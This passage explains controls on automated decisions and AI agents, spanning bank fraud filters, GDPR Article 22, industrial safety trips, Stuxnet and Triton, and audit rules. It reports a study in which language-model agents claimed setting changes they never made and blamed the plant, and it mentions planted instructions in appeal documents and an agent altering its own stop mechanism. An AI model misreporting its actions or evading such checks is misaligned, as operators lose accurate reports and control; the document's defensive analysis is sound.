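If the developers kept 1% of the good payments, a raw score of 0.9 corresponds to a fraud probability of only about 8%. The bank can check the corrected scores against results. About one in twenty of the payments scored at 5% should turn out to be fraudulent.

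The bank has to repeat this check regularly, because fraudsters change their methods and customers change their habits. But the results arrive late, since people may not notice a theft for weeks, and the bank seldom learns whether a payment it declined was genuine. It can let through a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline, which costs some money but shows how often declining them would have been wrong. It should also set an alarm on the number of blocks, so that someone investigates if the number doubles overnight.

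American banks long based their approach to such checks on 2011 guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring, clear responsibilities and models bought from suppliers. It is not enforceable, and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank for failing to comply.

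The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A fitted fraud model meets this definition, and Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones. The regulators exclude those because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes fixed rules that are not based on such theories.

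American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks now have to work out the risks of agentic AI themselves. The objection is fair, because the guidance would no longer cover a bank that replaced its fraud model with an agent, even though its system would be harder to predict. The regulators said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Meanwhile, consumer law applies whatever technique a bank uses.

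### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America learned this from a simple filter that needed little statistics. In 2020 it was paying unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 US states. The pandemic had put millions of people out of work, and that summer the number of cardholders reporting unauthorised transactions rose sharply.

Until 28 September, the bank investigated such reports. Staff might compare the transaction's location with the cardholder's home or habits, look at cash machine footage, or contact the cardholder, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022). The bank then switched to an automated filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank concluded that no error had occurred and, in most cases, froze the account. A person who reported a theft could therefore lose the stolen money, the rest of the balance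 and any new benefits, which the bank refused to accept into a frozen account.

The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that month that finding fraud required a detailed review of specific accounts, which the volume made "unmanageable", but it went ahead anyway. It also applied the filter to older claims from California and took back credits on more than 11,000 that it had already investigated and paid.

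The process for reversing a freeze was worse than the filter itself. The bank's letters to Californians rejected their claims without mentioning the freeze. From December it sent a second letter several days after the freeze, but some people never received it. To regain access, cardholders generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which had resolved only 1% of incoming calls in August. The bank had not warned the department about the filter. The only alternative was to complain of hardship through a politician, a lawyer or the media and hope the complaint reached the bank's executives.

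People went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. In March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, which let cardholders verify their identity with the bank itself. It stopped relying on the filter alone on 8 June 2021. By then the filter had rejected claims from more than 100,000 people, and the CFPB counts about 188,000 reports from people the bank had wrongly refused. The order doesn't give the number of fraudulent claims the filter stopped, so it is impossible to work out how often the filter was right.

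On 14 July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. The bank consented to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings. It had to repay the disputed transactions it had wrongly refused and pay a lump sum for the harm caused by the loss of access. Anyone with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A*, put the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars. The CFPB also prohibited the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing a benefit account solely because of an automated filter. The OCC ended its own order in June 2026, according to *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026).

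American law already contained a better way to handle the surge. A bank has ten business days to investigate a disputed transfer. It can take 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount, and 90 in certain cases. The credit lets the customer pay the rent during the investigation, and the bank has a reason to hurry because it bears the cost of delay. But a fraudster can spend the credit and disappear. The CFPB found that Bank of America had sometimes paid the credit late or not at all. In *U.S. Bank National Association*, it also penalised a second bank for late investigations on benefit cards, so the problem was not confined to one bank's filter.

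### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This probably covers a month-long freeze on somebody's only income but not a declined shoe purchase.

The article makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and contains safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law might authorise. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

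The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, which the EU Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023 in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only an outline, calling the details a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

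The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the agency had arrived at the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected without having to invoke it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores could be making the decisions itself if its client banks nearly always follow the scores. The court did not define how much reliance counts as strong.

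In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case in February 2025, the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result. A complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority weighs that claim against the person's right to know.

The European Commission then proposed to loosen Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the change, reports that the member states' draft compromise dropped it. Parliament was still preparing its position in June 2026, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The existing article therefore still applied, and the proposal could in principle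 return.

### When human review is nominal

The CFPB's order and Article 22 both restrict decisions that a program makes alone. European data protection authorities have said that a token human review doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A company could still appear to comply by paying someone to click "confirm", and the authorities would have to inspect the company to find out.

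The time needed for review is a major obstacle. At five minutes each, reviewing the 10,890 blocks in the earlier example would take about 900 hours for every million payments. A bank handling a million payments a day would need well over 100 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time releasing good payments. A company may be tempted to shorten the reviews instead. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

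In Poland, a program introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This is weaker evidence than Cigna's 1.2 seconds, because clerks would also rarely change its results if the program were nearly always right.

A bank can test its reviewers by planting cases whose correct answer it already knows. If it adds 50 genuine payments to the queue of suspected frauds and the reviewers release only three, their approval of a block is weak evidence of fraud. Reviewers are more likely to form their own view if they see the customer's history before the model's score. They also need information that the model lacked, which usually means contacting the customer, as Bank of America's staff had sometimes done before the filter.

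### AI agents that decide about people

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle reports of stolen money and permits it to reject claims and freeze accounts. A man loses his job and his spending changes, so the agent freezes his account. The freeze is wrong, even though the agent is authorised to make it and authentication, permissions and logs all work correctly. A limit on the value of payments has no effect, because no money has moved.

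The customer is often the first person who can tell that a freeze was a mistake, so appeal and redress are controls too, and the bank has to build them before the agent starts work. The system that carries out the freeze should also send the notice, so that no account can be frozen without one. The notice should state what has happened, why, and how to object. The bank should set a deadline for its answer, leave the customer enough money to live on until then, and compensate for any harm if the freeze was a mistake.

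The reason in the notice is harder to get right with an agent than with a filter. Bank of America could have told each cardholder which of the three indicators applied. An agent can write a fluent explanation that does not match what led to its decision. The bank should therefore save the records the agent read and log the tools it used, so that a reviewer can decide the case again from the evidence. The reviewer should not be another copy of the same model.

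Appeals also attract fraudsters. A thief who has taken over an account will ask the bank to unfreeze it, and may plant instructions for the agent in the supporting documents. An agent can collect the documents, but the final check of the customer's identity should be a fixed procedure that no text can change.

An agent could freeze thousands of accounts before the first appeal arrives, so the bank needs a cap on freezes per hour. It also can't take the lack of an appeal as proof that a freeze was right. Many people give up, particularly after hours on hold, and those with the least money may find it hardest to persist. The bank needs to check a random sample of the cases in which nobody appealed. When an appeal succeeds, the bank should look for other customers whom the agent treated the same way and correct their cases without waiting for complaints. Bank of America had taken back credits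 from cardholders in California, and until at least December 2021 it restored them only for those who asked.

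## Industrial controllers and independent safety systems

A plant can't undo a fire caused by overflowing solvent the way a bank can release a frozen account and compensate the customer. Plants with such hazards therefore install a second system alongside the control program. This system measures the dangerous condition itself and stops the equipment regardless of what the control program commands.

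### The scan cycle

Suppose a PLC keeps the level in a solvent tank at about 60% by adjusting a valve on the inlet pipe. It does this by repeating a loop called the scan cycle. Instrumentation Tools' *PLC Operation Sequence* lists the steps, which for the tank would be:

1. The PLC tests its own hardware and resets its watchdog timer.
2. It reads every sensor and copies the values into memory. The level is 63%.
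3. It runs the program from top to bottom on the copied values. The level is above 60%, so the program calculates a smaller valve opening.
4. It sends the result to the valve, which begins to close.

The loop typically repeats 10 to 100 times a second. The copying in step 2 keeps each value fixed while the program runs, so one line can't act on an emergency stop that an earlier line missed. It also delays the response. At 10 scans a second, a change just after step 2 waits for the next scan, and the PLC may take 0.2 seconds to respond. That is fast enough for a tank. For faster machines, PLCs have special functions that read a sensor directly. Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules* describes a version in which the controller can also sleep at the end of each loop until the next one is due, which keeps the timing regular.

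The watchdog timer is a countdown that the PLC has to restart on every scan. If the program gets stuck, the countdown runs out and the PLC shuts down. The alert for a missing success signal from a scheduled job works on the same principle, but the watchdog acts within a fraction of a second and doesn't need a person.

A watchdog doesn't check whether the program is doing the right thing. If the level sensor sticks at 40%, the program will keep opening the valve until the tank overflows, and the watchdog won't trip because every scan will finish on time.

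### Interlocks and the high-level trip

An interlock is a rule that blocks or forces an action under a stated condition, such as the one that stops a microwave oven when someone opens the door. At the tank, an interlock might prevent the outlet pump from starting while the valve behind it is closed. Many interlocks are lines in the PLC's program, which is enough to protect a pump. But a line that closes the inlet at 90% would not work with the stuck sensor, because the program would still read 40%.

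The company therefore installs a separate high-level trip with its own level switch at the 90% mark, its own small safety controller or relay, and its own shut-off valve on the inlet pipe. When the solvent reaches the switch, the trip closes the shut-off valve, which stays closed until a person resets it. Even if the PLC opens its own valve fully, no solvent will flow because both valves are on the same pipe.

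The trip should also fail in the safe direction. A spring pushes the shut-off valve closed, and compressed air holds it open only while the trip's circuit has power. A power cut, a broken wire or a loss of air therefore closes the valve, but this means harmless faults also stop production. Some plants use three switches and trip when at least two signal danger, so one faulty switch can neither stop the plant nor prevent a trip.

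An alarm at 80% gives the operator time to act before the trip closes the inlet. If the level rises by at most 1% a minute, the operator has at least ten minutes.

### Safety integrity levels

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission cover systems like this trip. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 to those in the process industry, such as chemical plants and refineries. Both call for separating the safety system from the control system, mainly because control system failures often make the trip necessary. If one fault can disable both, the trip may not work when it is needed. Engineers also often change control programs to improve production, and with a shared system they would have to recheck the safety functions after each change. A small separate system is easier to test thoroughly, and fewer people need access to it.

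The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is rarely needed, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function won't work when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
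| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For functions in frequent or continuous use, engineers instead count dangerous failures per hour, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, explains.

The company uses the risk to work out which level it needs. If the PLC or its sensor would cause an overflow once in ten years, and the company accepts no more than one in 1,000 years, the trip may fail at most once in 100 demands. Each level also sets requirements for how engineers design, program and test the system. Unlike a valve, software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, so the standards control how people write it.

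### The chance that a trip fails

A trip may not be needed for years, so its switch can corrode or its valve can stick open without anyone noticing. According to HSE, periodic tests are meant to reveal these dangerous undetected faults.

Let λ be the rate of these faults per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. If the trip works just after a test, the chance that it has failed by time *t* is about λ*t*, as long as this is small. The average over the whole interval is

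PFD = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

With 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures an hour and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), this gives

2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The trip is therefore within SIL 2, and with one demand every ten years the tank should overflow about once in 1,100 years. Testing twice a year would halve the figure to 0.0044. If the company skips a yearly test, the average over the two years doubles to 0.0175, and the trip falls to SIL 1 with no change to the equipment. The formula assumes that a test finds every fault and that the technician leaves the trip in working order.

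Suppose the company adds a second channel, with its own switch, logic and valve, so that either channel can stop the flow. The average probability that both channels have failed is then (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.0001. This is somewhat higher than the 0.00008 obtained by squaring 0.0088, because both channels are most likely to have failed late in the year, just before the test.

This assumes that the two channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards together. The same solvent residue might clog both level switches, for example, or one technician might set both at the wrong height. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the shared part alone contributes a tenth of 0.0088. The table gives the results as failures per 100,000 demands:

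| Design | From independent faults | From shared causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 876 | – | 876 |
| Two channels, nothing shared | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Two channels, 10% shared | 8.3 | 87.6 | 95.9 |
| Three channels, 10% shared | 0.1 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Two channels, 2% shared | 9.8 | 17.5 | 27.3 |

If 10% of a channel's failures come from causes that also disable the other channel, the second channel makes the trip about nine times more reliable, instead of 86 times with no shared causes. The probability that the trip fails is then about 0.001, and shared causes account for over 90% of it. A third identical channel hardly helps if a shared cause disables all three. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 2% prevents more than 70% of the failures without adding a channel.

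HSE recommends doing this with different technologies, physical separation, and independent power, other utilities, maintenance and testing. A company could pair an electronic level switch with a mechanical float and have different technicians test them in different months. The same reasoning applies if one AI model reviews another's work.

### Stuxnet, Triton and the attacks of 2026

The arithmetic treats failures as accidents. An attacker can cause several at once, and can choose the moment.

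Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010, altered the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The centrifuges ran at damaging speeds while the operators' screens displayed recordings of normal readings. Many centrifuges are thought to have failed before anyone suspected the controllers. A screen displays only what a controller reports, so a plant needs at least one instrument whose readings don't pass through that controller, and a glass gauge on the side of the solvent tank would be enough.

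The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, targeted a safety system. The attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to alter their programming. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down in June and again in August, and investigators then found the malware. Nobody was hurt. If the attackers had succeeded, the plant could have kept running without its last protection. The safety controllers were separate devices, but the attackers could use the plant's network to reach the computer that engineers used to program them, and somebody had left the controllers' key switch in the programming position. A safety system therefore needs separate network connections and programming tools as well as separate hardware.

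Attackers still use both methods. The FBI and six other US bodies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in April and updated it on 22 July. The advisory covers attacks on internet-connected PLCs in government services, water and energy. The attackers falsified operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning. At one site they loaded a program that left the ordinary control logic in place but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Some victims suffered interruptions and financial losses.

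The attackers could do this because they could reprogram the controller that held the shutdown logic. The same attack would remove the tank's 90% rule if the rule were a line in the PLC's program, but not if a float switch wired to a relay enforced it, because that circuit has no program to replace.

The FBI and its partners tell operators to take PLCs off the public internet, route remote access through a gateway, and keep the physical switch in the "run" position. Operators should check the program first, because the switch locks in whatever program is loaded, including an attacker's. They should check backups too. Malicious logic from a similar campaign in 2023, which affected at least 75 devices, was still turning up in 2026.

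### Official advice on AI in plants

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on AI in the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Plants mostly use predictive models near the equipment and tend to use language models on the business side, sometimes with exported plant data.

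The agencies advise plants to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice. A person can approve a new target level for the tank once an hour, but not the valve adjustments a PLC makes ten times a second, so human approval suits slow decisions made above the PLC. The agencies also warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand, so a plant that counts on them to take over has to let them practise.

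As a fail-safe, CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should decide beforehand what will trigger the return and plan how to bypass or replace the AI. If an AI system set the tank's target level, for example, the PLC could accept only targets between 40% and 75%, and return to 60% after five minutes without a valid target. The high-level trip would remain unchanged.

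The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. This works for an AI that only advises operators, but an AI that changes settings needs a connection into the plant, which an attacker could also use.

### Trials of AI in plant control

AI already controls part of at least one large plant. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, and are not language models. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator before connecting them to a control system with the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa reports that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity.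 These are the supplier's own early results, and the evaluation was still under way.

Language models are at an earlier stage. *From Detection to Action* (2026) concludes that their abilities "do not yet amount to deployable fault handling" in plants where safety is critical. Researchers have largely settled on a design in which the model proposes an action and separate software checks it against rules or a simulation before anything moves. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) also recommends this design.

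The most ambitious test of this design used a simulated chemical plant. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), Khalid Alhazmi of the chemical company SABIC examines disturbances that ordinary controllers can't handle. The usual last resort is to trip the plant, but this halts production, and accidents are concentrated in startups and shutdowns. Alhazmi instead let a language model try to keep the plant running. The model could change a target within limits, switch on a prepared protective function, run an approved procedure, do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way.

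Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. With the basic controllers alone, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet-5 set to reason at length, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39, but a fixed table of rules with the same information did equally well, as did the plant's own advanced controls. The model was better than the rule table at diagnosis, identifying the cause in all 15 dangerous runs compared with only two for the table.

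Fifteen successes are far too few for a safety claim. A system that fails 18% of the time would pass all 15 independent tests about once in 20 attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the upper limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, would take about 300 runs without a failure. Alhazmi's 15 runs also covered only five scenarios, repeated with different noise. He claims no SIL and leaves the plant's safety system in place.

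Across four versions of the test with three different models, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip. In one, GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its changes drained a vessel. Each change had passed the software's checks, which looked at one action at a time. The trip still worked because it measured the level in the vessel, not the actions that led to it. Alhazmi also removed the checks for Sonnet-5 and still got 39 successes, which he takes as evidence that the model's decisions were sound. It also means that his main test provides little evidence about the checks, which had rejected only three of that model's proposals.

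In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested language-model agents on a real air-handling system that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. They asked the agents to raise the humidity or temperature slightly. Every command went through a software layer that checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the requested change was too large or too soon after the last one.

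The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The layer rejected 25 of their 61 commands, 15 for trying to change a setting that was off limits and nine for exceeding the limit on total change. The number of rejections was high partly because Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setting they could use. Every change to a setting during the runs went through the layer.

The agents controlled the plant more reliably than they reported on it. In at least four runs, an agent reported changes it had never made. One agent issued no command for over three hours but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. When it noticed that the setting had not changed, it blamed the plant. An operator who relied on the agent's messages would have been misled much as the operators at Natanz were, although nobody had attacked this system. Joo and Kim could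 find the false reports because the software layer read back each value it wrote and kept its own record.

### What an independent trip needs

A trip on an AI agent needs an unsafe state that an instrument can measure, and a safe state that the trip can bring about. The tank has both, since 90% is easy to detect and a closed inlet is safe. Trading has them too, because a kill switch can leave a firm with no open orders. Many office tasks lack one or the other:

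| Agent's task | Sign of danger | State after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices | More than €300,000 in one night | Some suppliers wait a day |
| Delete old files | More than 1,000 deletions in an hour | Remaining files are safe, and backups restore the rest |
| Move a database to a new server | Record counts differ | Half the records may be in each place |
| Answer complaints | No instrument detects a wrong promise | Sent messages stay sent, and other customers wait |

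A trip works best for invoices, because the bank can add up the payments without relying on the agent, and refusing further ones does little harm. For complaints, a program can detect a credit card number in a message but not a misleading sentence. A second language model could judge each message, but its error rate is unknown and may depend on how the first model words the message.

Companies can sometimes create the missing safe state. A mail system can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, so that stopping the agent also cancels any messages still waiting. An administrator can keep the old database unchanged until the new one has passed its checks, and go back to it if needed. These precautions add delay or use extra storage, but neither depends on how the agent behaves.

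Like the limits on payments, the trip has to be something the agent can't change. An agent that administers the company's servers may be able to change the program that is supposed to stop it, and might do so just because a limit is blocking its task. A trip that the agent could change would have the same weakness that Triton exploited.

The λ*T*/2 formula also assumes that the plant rarely needs the trip, but Joo and Kim's layer refused 25 commands in 14 runs. If an agent sends a dangerous command every day, the first hidden failure of the trip will cause an accident within about a day, long before the yearly test. Accidents then happen about as often as the trip fails, which at 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour is once in 57 years, compared with once in 1,100 years for the tank. Many refused commands would have done no harm, so accidents might be rarer than that. But a company that lets an agent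 set off the trip every day is using it as an ordinary control, and needs another trip behind it.

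## Segregation of duties and the audit of automated controls

In an office, the independent safeguard is often a second person. Buying from supplier S204 takes three decisions, and the company gives each to a different employee. Anna adds the supplier and its bank details to the ledger, Ben approves the invoice once the goods have arrived, and Maria Keller releases the payment.

If Anna could do all three, she could invent a supplier with her own bank account, approve its invoice and pay herself. With the duties divided, she would have to persuade Ben to approve an invoice for goods that never came. The division also catches honest mistakes, because Maria may notice an invoice that Ben has approved twice.

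### Static and dynamic rules

Static segregation takes effect when an administrator assigns roles. The company lists roles that no identity may hold together, such as "supplier editor" and "payment releaser", and the system refuses to give Anna the second if she has the first. Such a list is easy to audit but can miss conflicts. A role called "month-end helper" might include the right to release payments, so the system should compare the permissions inside the roles, not just their names. The ledger's list also doesn't cover Anna's rights in the bank's system, or a second account in her name.

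A finance department of three people can't divide roles so strictly, because one holiday would stop all payments. Dynamic segregation lets Ben and Maria each hold both rights, but doesn't let the same person use both on one invoice. The ledger has to record who took each step:

| Request | Who asks | Earlier steps on this invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve INV4711 | Ben | None | Allowed |
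| Pay INV4711 | Ben | Ben approved it | Refused |
| Pay INV4711 | Maria | Ben approved it | Allowed |
| Approve INV4712 | Maria | None | Allowed |

An AI agent can hide a breach of segregation of duties. If Maria approves an invoice and her agent pays it, the ledger records two identities even though the agent is acting for Maria. The ledger should therefore compare users, using the "sub" claim in a delegated token to identify the user each agent works for.

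### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned such bookkeeping practices into a security model. Military models of the time mainly controlled who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about who can change their data, and how. Their model has four main parts:

- Constrained data are the records whose correctness the company has to protect, such as the supplier list, the invoices and the ledger balances.
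- Certified procedures are the only programs that may change constrained data. Someone has to certify that each procedure always leaves the data in a valid state if it starts from one.
- Verification procedures check that the data are valid, for instance that debits equal credits.
- Permitted combinations specify which user may run which procedure on which data.

| User | Procedure | Data |
|---|---|---|
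| Anna | Add supplier | Supplier list |
| Ben | Approve invoice | Invoices and delivery records |
| Maria | Pay invoice | Approved invoices and one bank account |

Under the Clark-Wilson model, Ben can change an invoice only by running "approve invoice", which requires a delivery record and adds an entry to a log. If he instead had permission to write to the invoice table, he could use any program to change any field. Someone also has to certify that the permitted combinations of user, program and data keep conflicting duties apart, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.

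The model requires any procedure that accepts outside data, such as a supplier's invoice, to either turn it into valid data or reject it, for every possible input. A programmer can meet this rule for a payment form with a few lines of code that accept a positive number and refuse anything else. Nobody can certify that a language model reading invoices follows this rule, because the input can be any text, including instructions.

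An AI agent therefore belongs with the users in the table's first column. It may request "pay invoice", but the certified procedure checks the request and changes the ledger. An agent that could also edit that procedure would break the rule that separates certifying a procedure from running it.

### How auditors come to rely on a program

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires the management of a listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on these controls. Auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises them.

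Under AS 2201, an auditor has to test a control directly and can't conclude that it works just because the accounts contain no errors. If Ben compares invoices with deliveries by hand, the auditor has to look at a sample of his work, because he may have been careful in March but not in June.

Automated controls need less testing than manual ones. Many ledgers carry out a three-way match, which allows a payment only if the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice agree within a set tolerance. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes how to test this in SAP software. The auditor reviews the tolerance values, then enters one transaction that should pass and one that should fail. With a tolerance of 2% on an order of €1,000, the ledger should allow an invoice for €1,015 and block one for €1,030.

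A year later, AS 2201 lets the auditor use a "benchmarking" strategy and skip these tests. The argument for doing so has six premises:

1. The control is entirely automated, so it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.
2. The auditor tested it at an earlier date, the baseline, and it worked.
3. The program has not changed since then.
4. The tables and settings it uses are still correct.
5. The company's general IT controls work. These cover changes to programs, access to programs and the running of the computers, and the auditor keeps testing them.
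6. The same program with the same data and settings gives the same result.

The control therefore still works. The fifth premise supports the third and fourth, because with good general controls nobody could have altered the program or its settings unnoticed. AS 2201 doesn't state the sixth premise, which hardly anyone would have questioned when the PCAOB adopted the standard in 2007.

The auditor has to retest the control after some time, and sooner if errors would be serious or the business has changed. For example, a control that worked only because every amount in a file was positive may fail once the company starts recording refunds there as negative amounts.

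### Why the argument fails for an AI agent

Suppose the company removes the three-way match and has an agent read the order, the delivery note and the invoice, then decide whether they agree.

| Premise | Match in ordinary code | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| No dependence on attention | Holds | Holds for people, but the agent may overlook things itself |
| Baseline test | Two transactions show how the rule works | Two transactions show only how the agent handled those two |
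| Program unchanged | The auditor can compare program dates or hashes | The supplier may change the model without changing its name |
| Tables and settings correct | A few tolerance values | Also the prompt and every document the agent can retrieve |
| General IT controls work | They cover every change | They cover the company's changes but not the model supplier's |
| Same input, same result | Holds | Often fails |

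The agent's behaviour can change between January and December even if its configuration page looks the same. The vendor may have updated the model, or an employee may have saved a memo about "urgent suppliers" in a folder that the agent searches. Even if nothing has changed, the agent may accept an invoice that it refused the first time.

AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially suitable for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code, because changes are then unlikely. Suppliers of language models change them often, even though the companies that rent them can't modify them. Some suppliers let customers keep a fixed version, which restores the third premise for as long as that version is available but doesn't restore the sixth.

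When a company buys a service from outside, the supplier's own auditor can test the supplier's controls and write a report. The report might show that a model supplier approves and records each release properly, but it wouldn't show that the company's agent compares invoices correctly. To check that, the company's auditor could redo a sample of the agent's decisions from the original documents, a kind of test that AS 2201 also allows.

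The auditor then has to treat the agent more like Ben than like a program. If she checks 59 randomly chosen decisions and finds no error, she can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). If the model changed, she would have to start again. The company can avoid most of this work by keeping the three-way match in ordinary code and using the agent for the tasks around it, such as asking a supplier for a missing delivery note. The auditor can still benchmark the match in that case.

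### Guidance from COSO and the audit regulators

Companies have already faced a milder version of this with robotic process automation (RPA), in which software bots carry out fixed tasks using the same screens as employees. A bot that takes over both Anna's and Ben's work can end up with the access rights of both, so the rules on conflicting roles have to cover bots too. But a bot's script stays the same until somebody edits it, so a bot is much easier to audit than an agent. The main complication is that a redesigned screen can make an unchanged bot type an amount into the wrong field, so change controls have to cover the screens as well as the script.

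COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. It had already issued guidance on RPA, and in February 2026 it released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*. The new guidance starts from the difference between bots that follow fixed logic and generative AI, whose output is probabilistic. It advises companies to consider first whether ordinary automation would do the job more reliably, and to treat generative AI's output as claims that need validation.

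COSO recommends that companies control prompts, models and data connections like other system settings, with a version history, approvals and a way to restore earlier versions. It also recommends reassessing the risks before any significant change takes effect, including one made by the supplier. This would restore much of the third and fourth premises, provided the supplier announces its changes. COSO also warns that an agent that routes work between people can create unintended conflicts of duties, and it recommends testing the routing in simulation first.

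The most useful part for auditors is COSO's definition of reliance. A company relies on AI when it uses the AI's output as part of its evidence that a financial control works, for example when a manager approves matched entries using only that output. It must then document the prompt, settings and model version, explain its sampling, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an employee repeats the matching for all items or for a sample, COSO doesn't count this as reliance and says the company may need less evidence. That seems too lenient when the employee checks only a sample. If Ben repeats 20 of 200 matches, the agent's output is still the company's only evidence for the other 180.

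COSO's advice isn't binding, and the PCAOB has moved more slowly. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind and that audit firms needed "clear principle-based guidance" on using AI. Dozens of comment letters then urged the PCAOB to put AI near the top of its agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). In July 2026 the PCAOB appointed a council on modernising its inspections, with AI among its topics, and asked for comments on a draft strategic plan (Center for Audit Quality (2026)). None of this changes the benchmarking rules, nor do the amendments to AS 2201 that take effect in December 2026.

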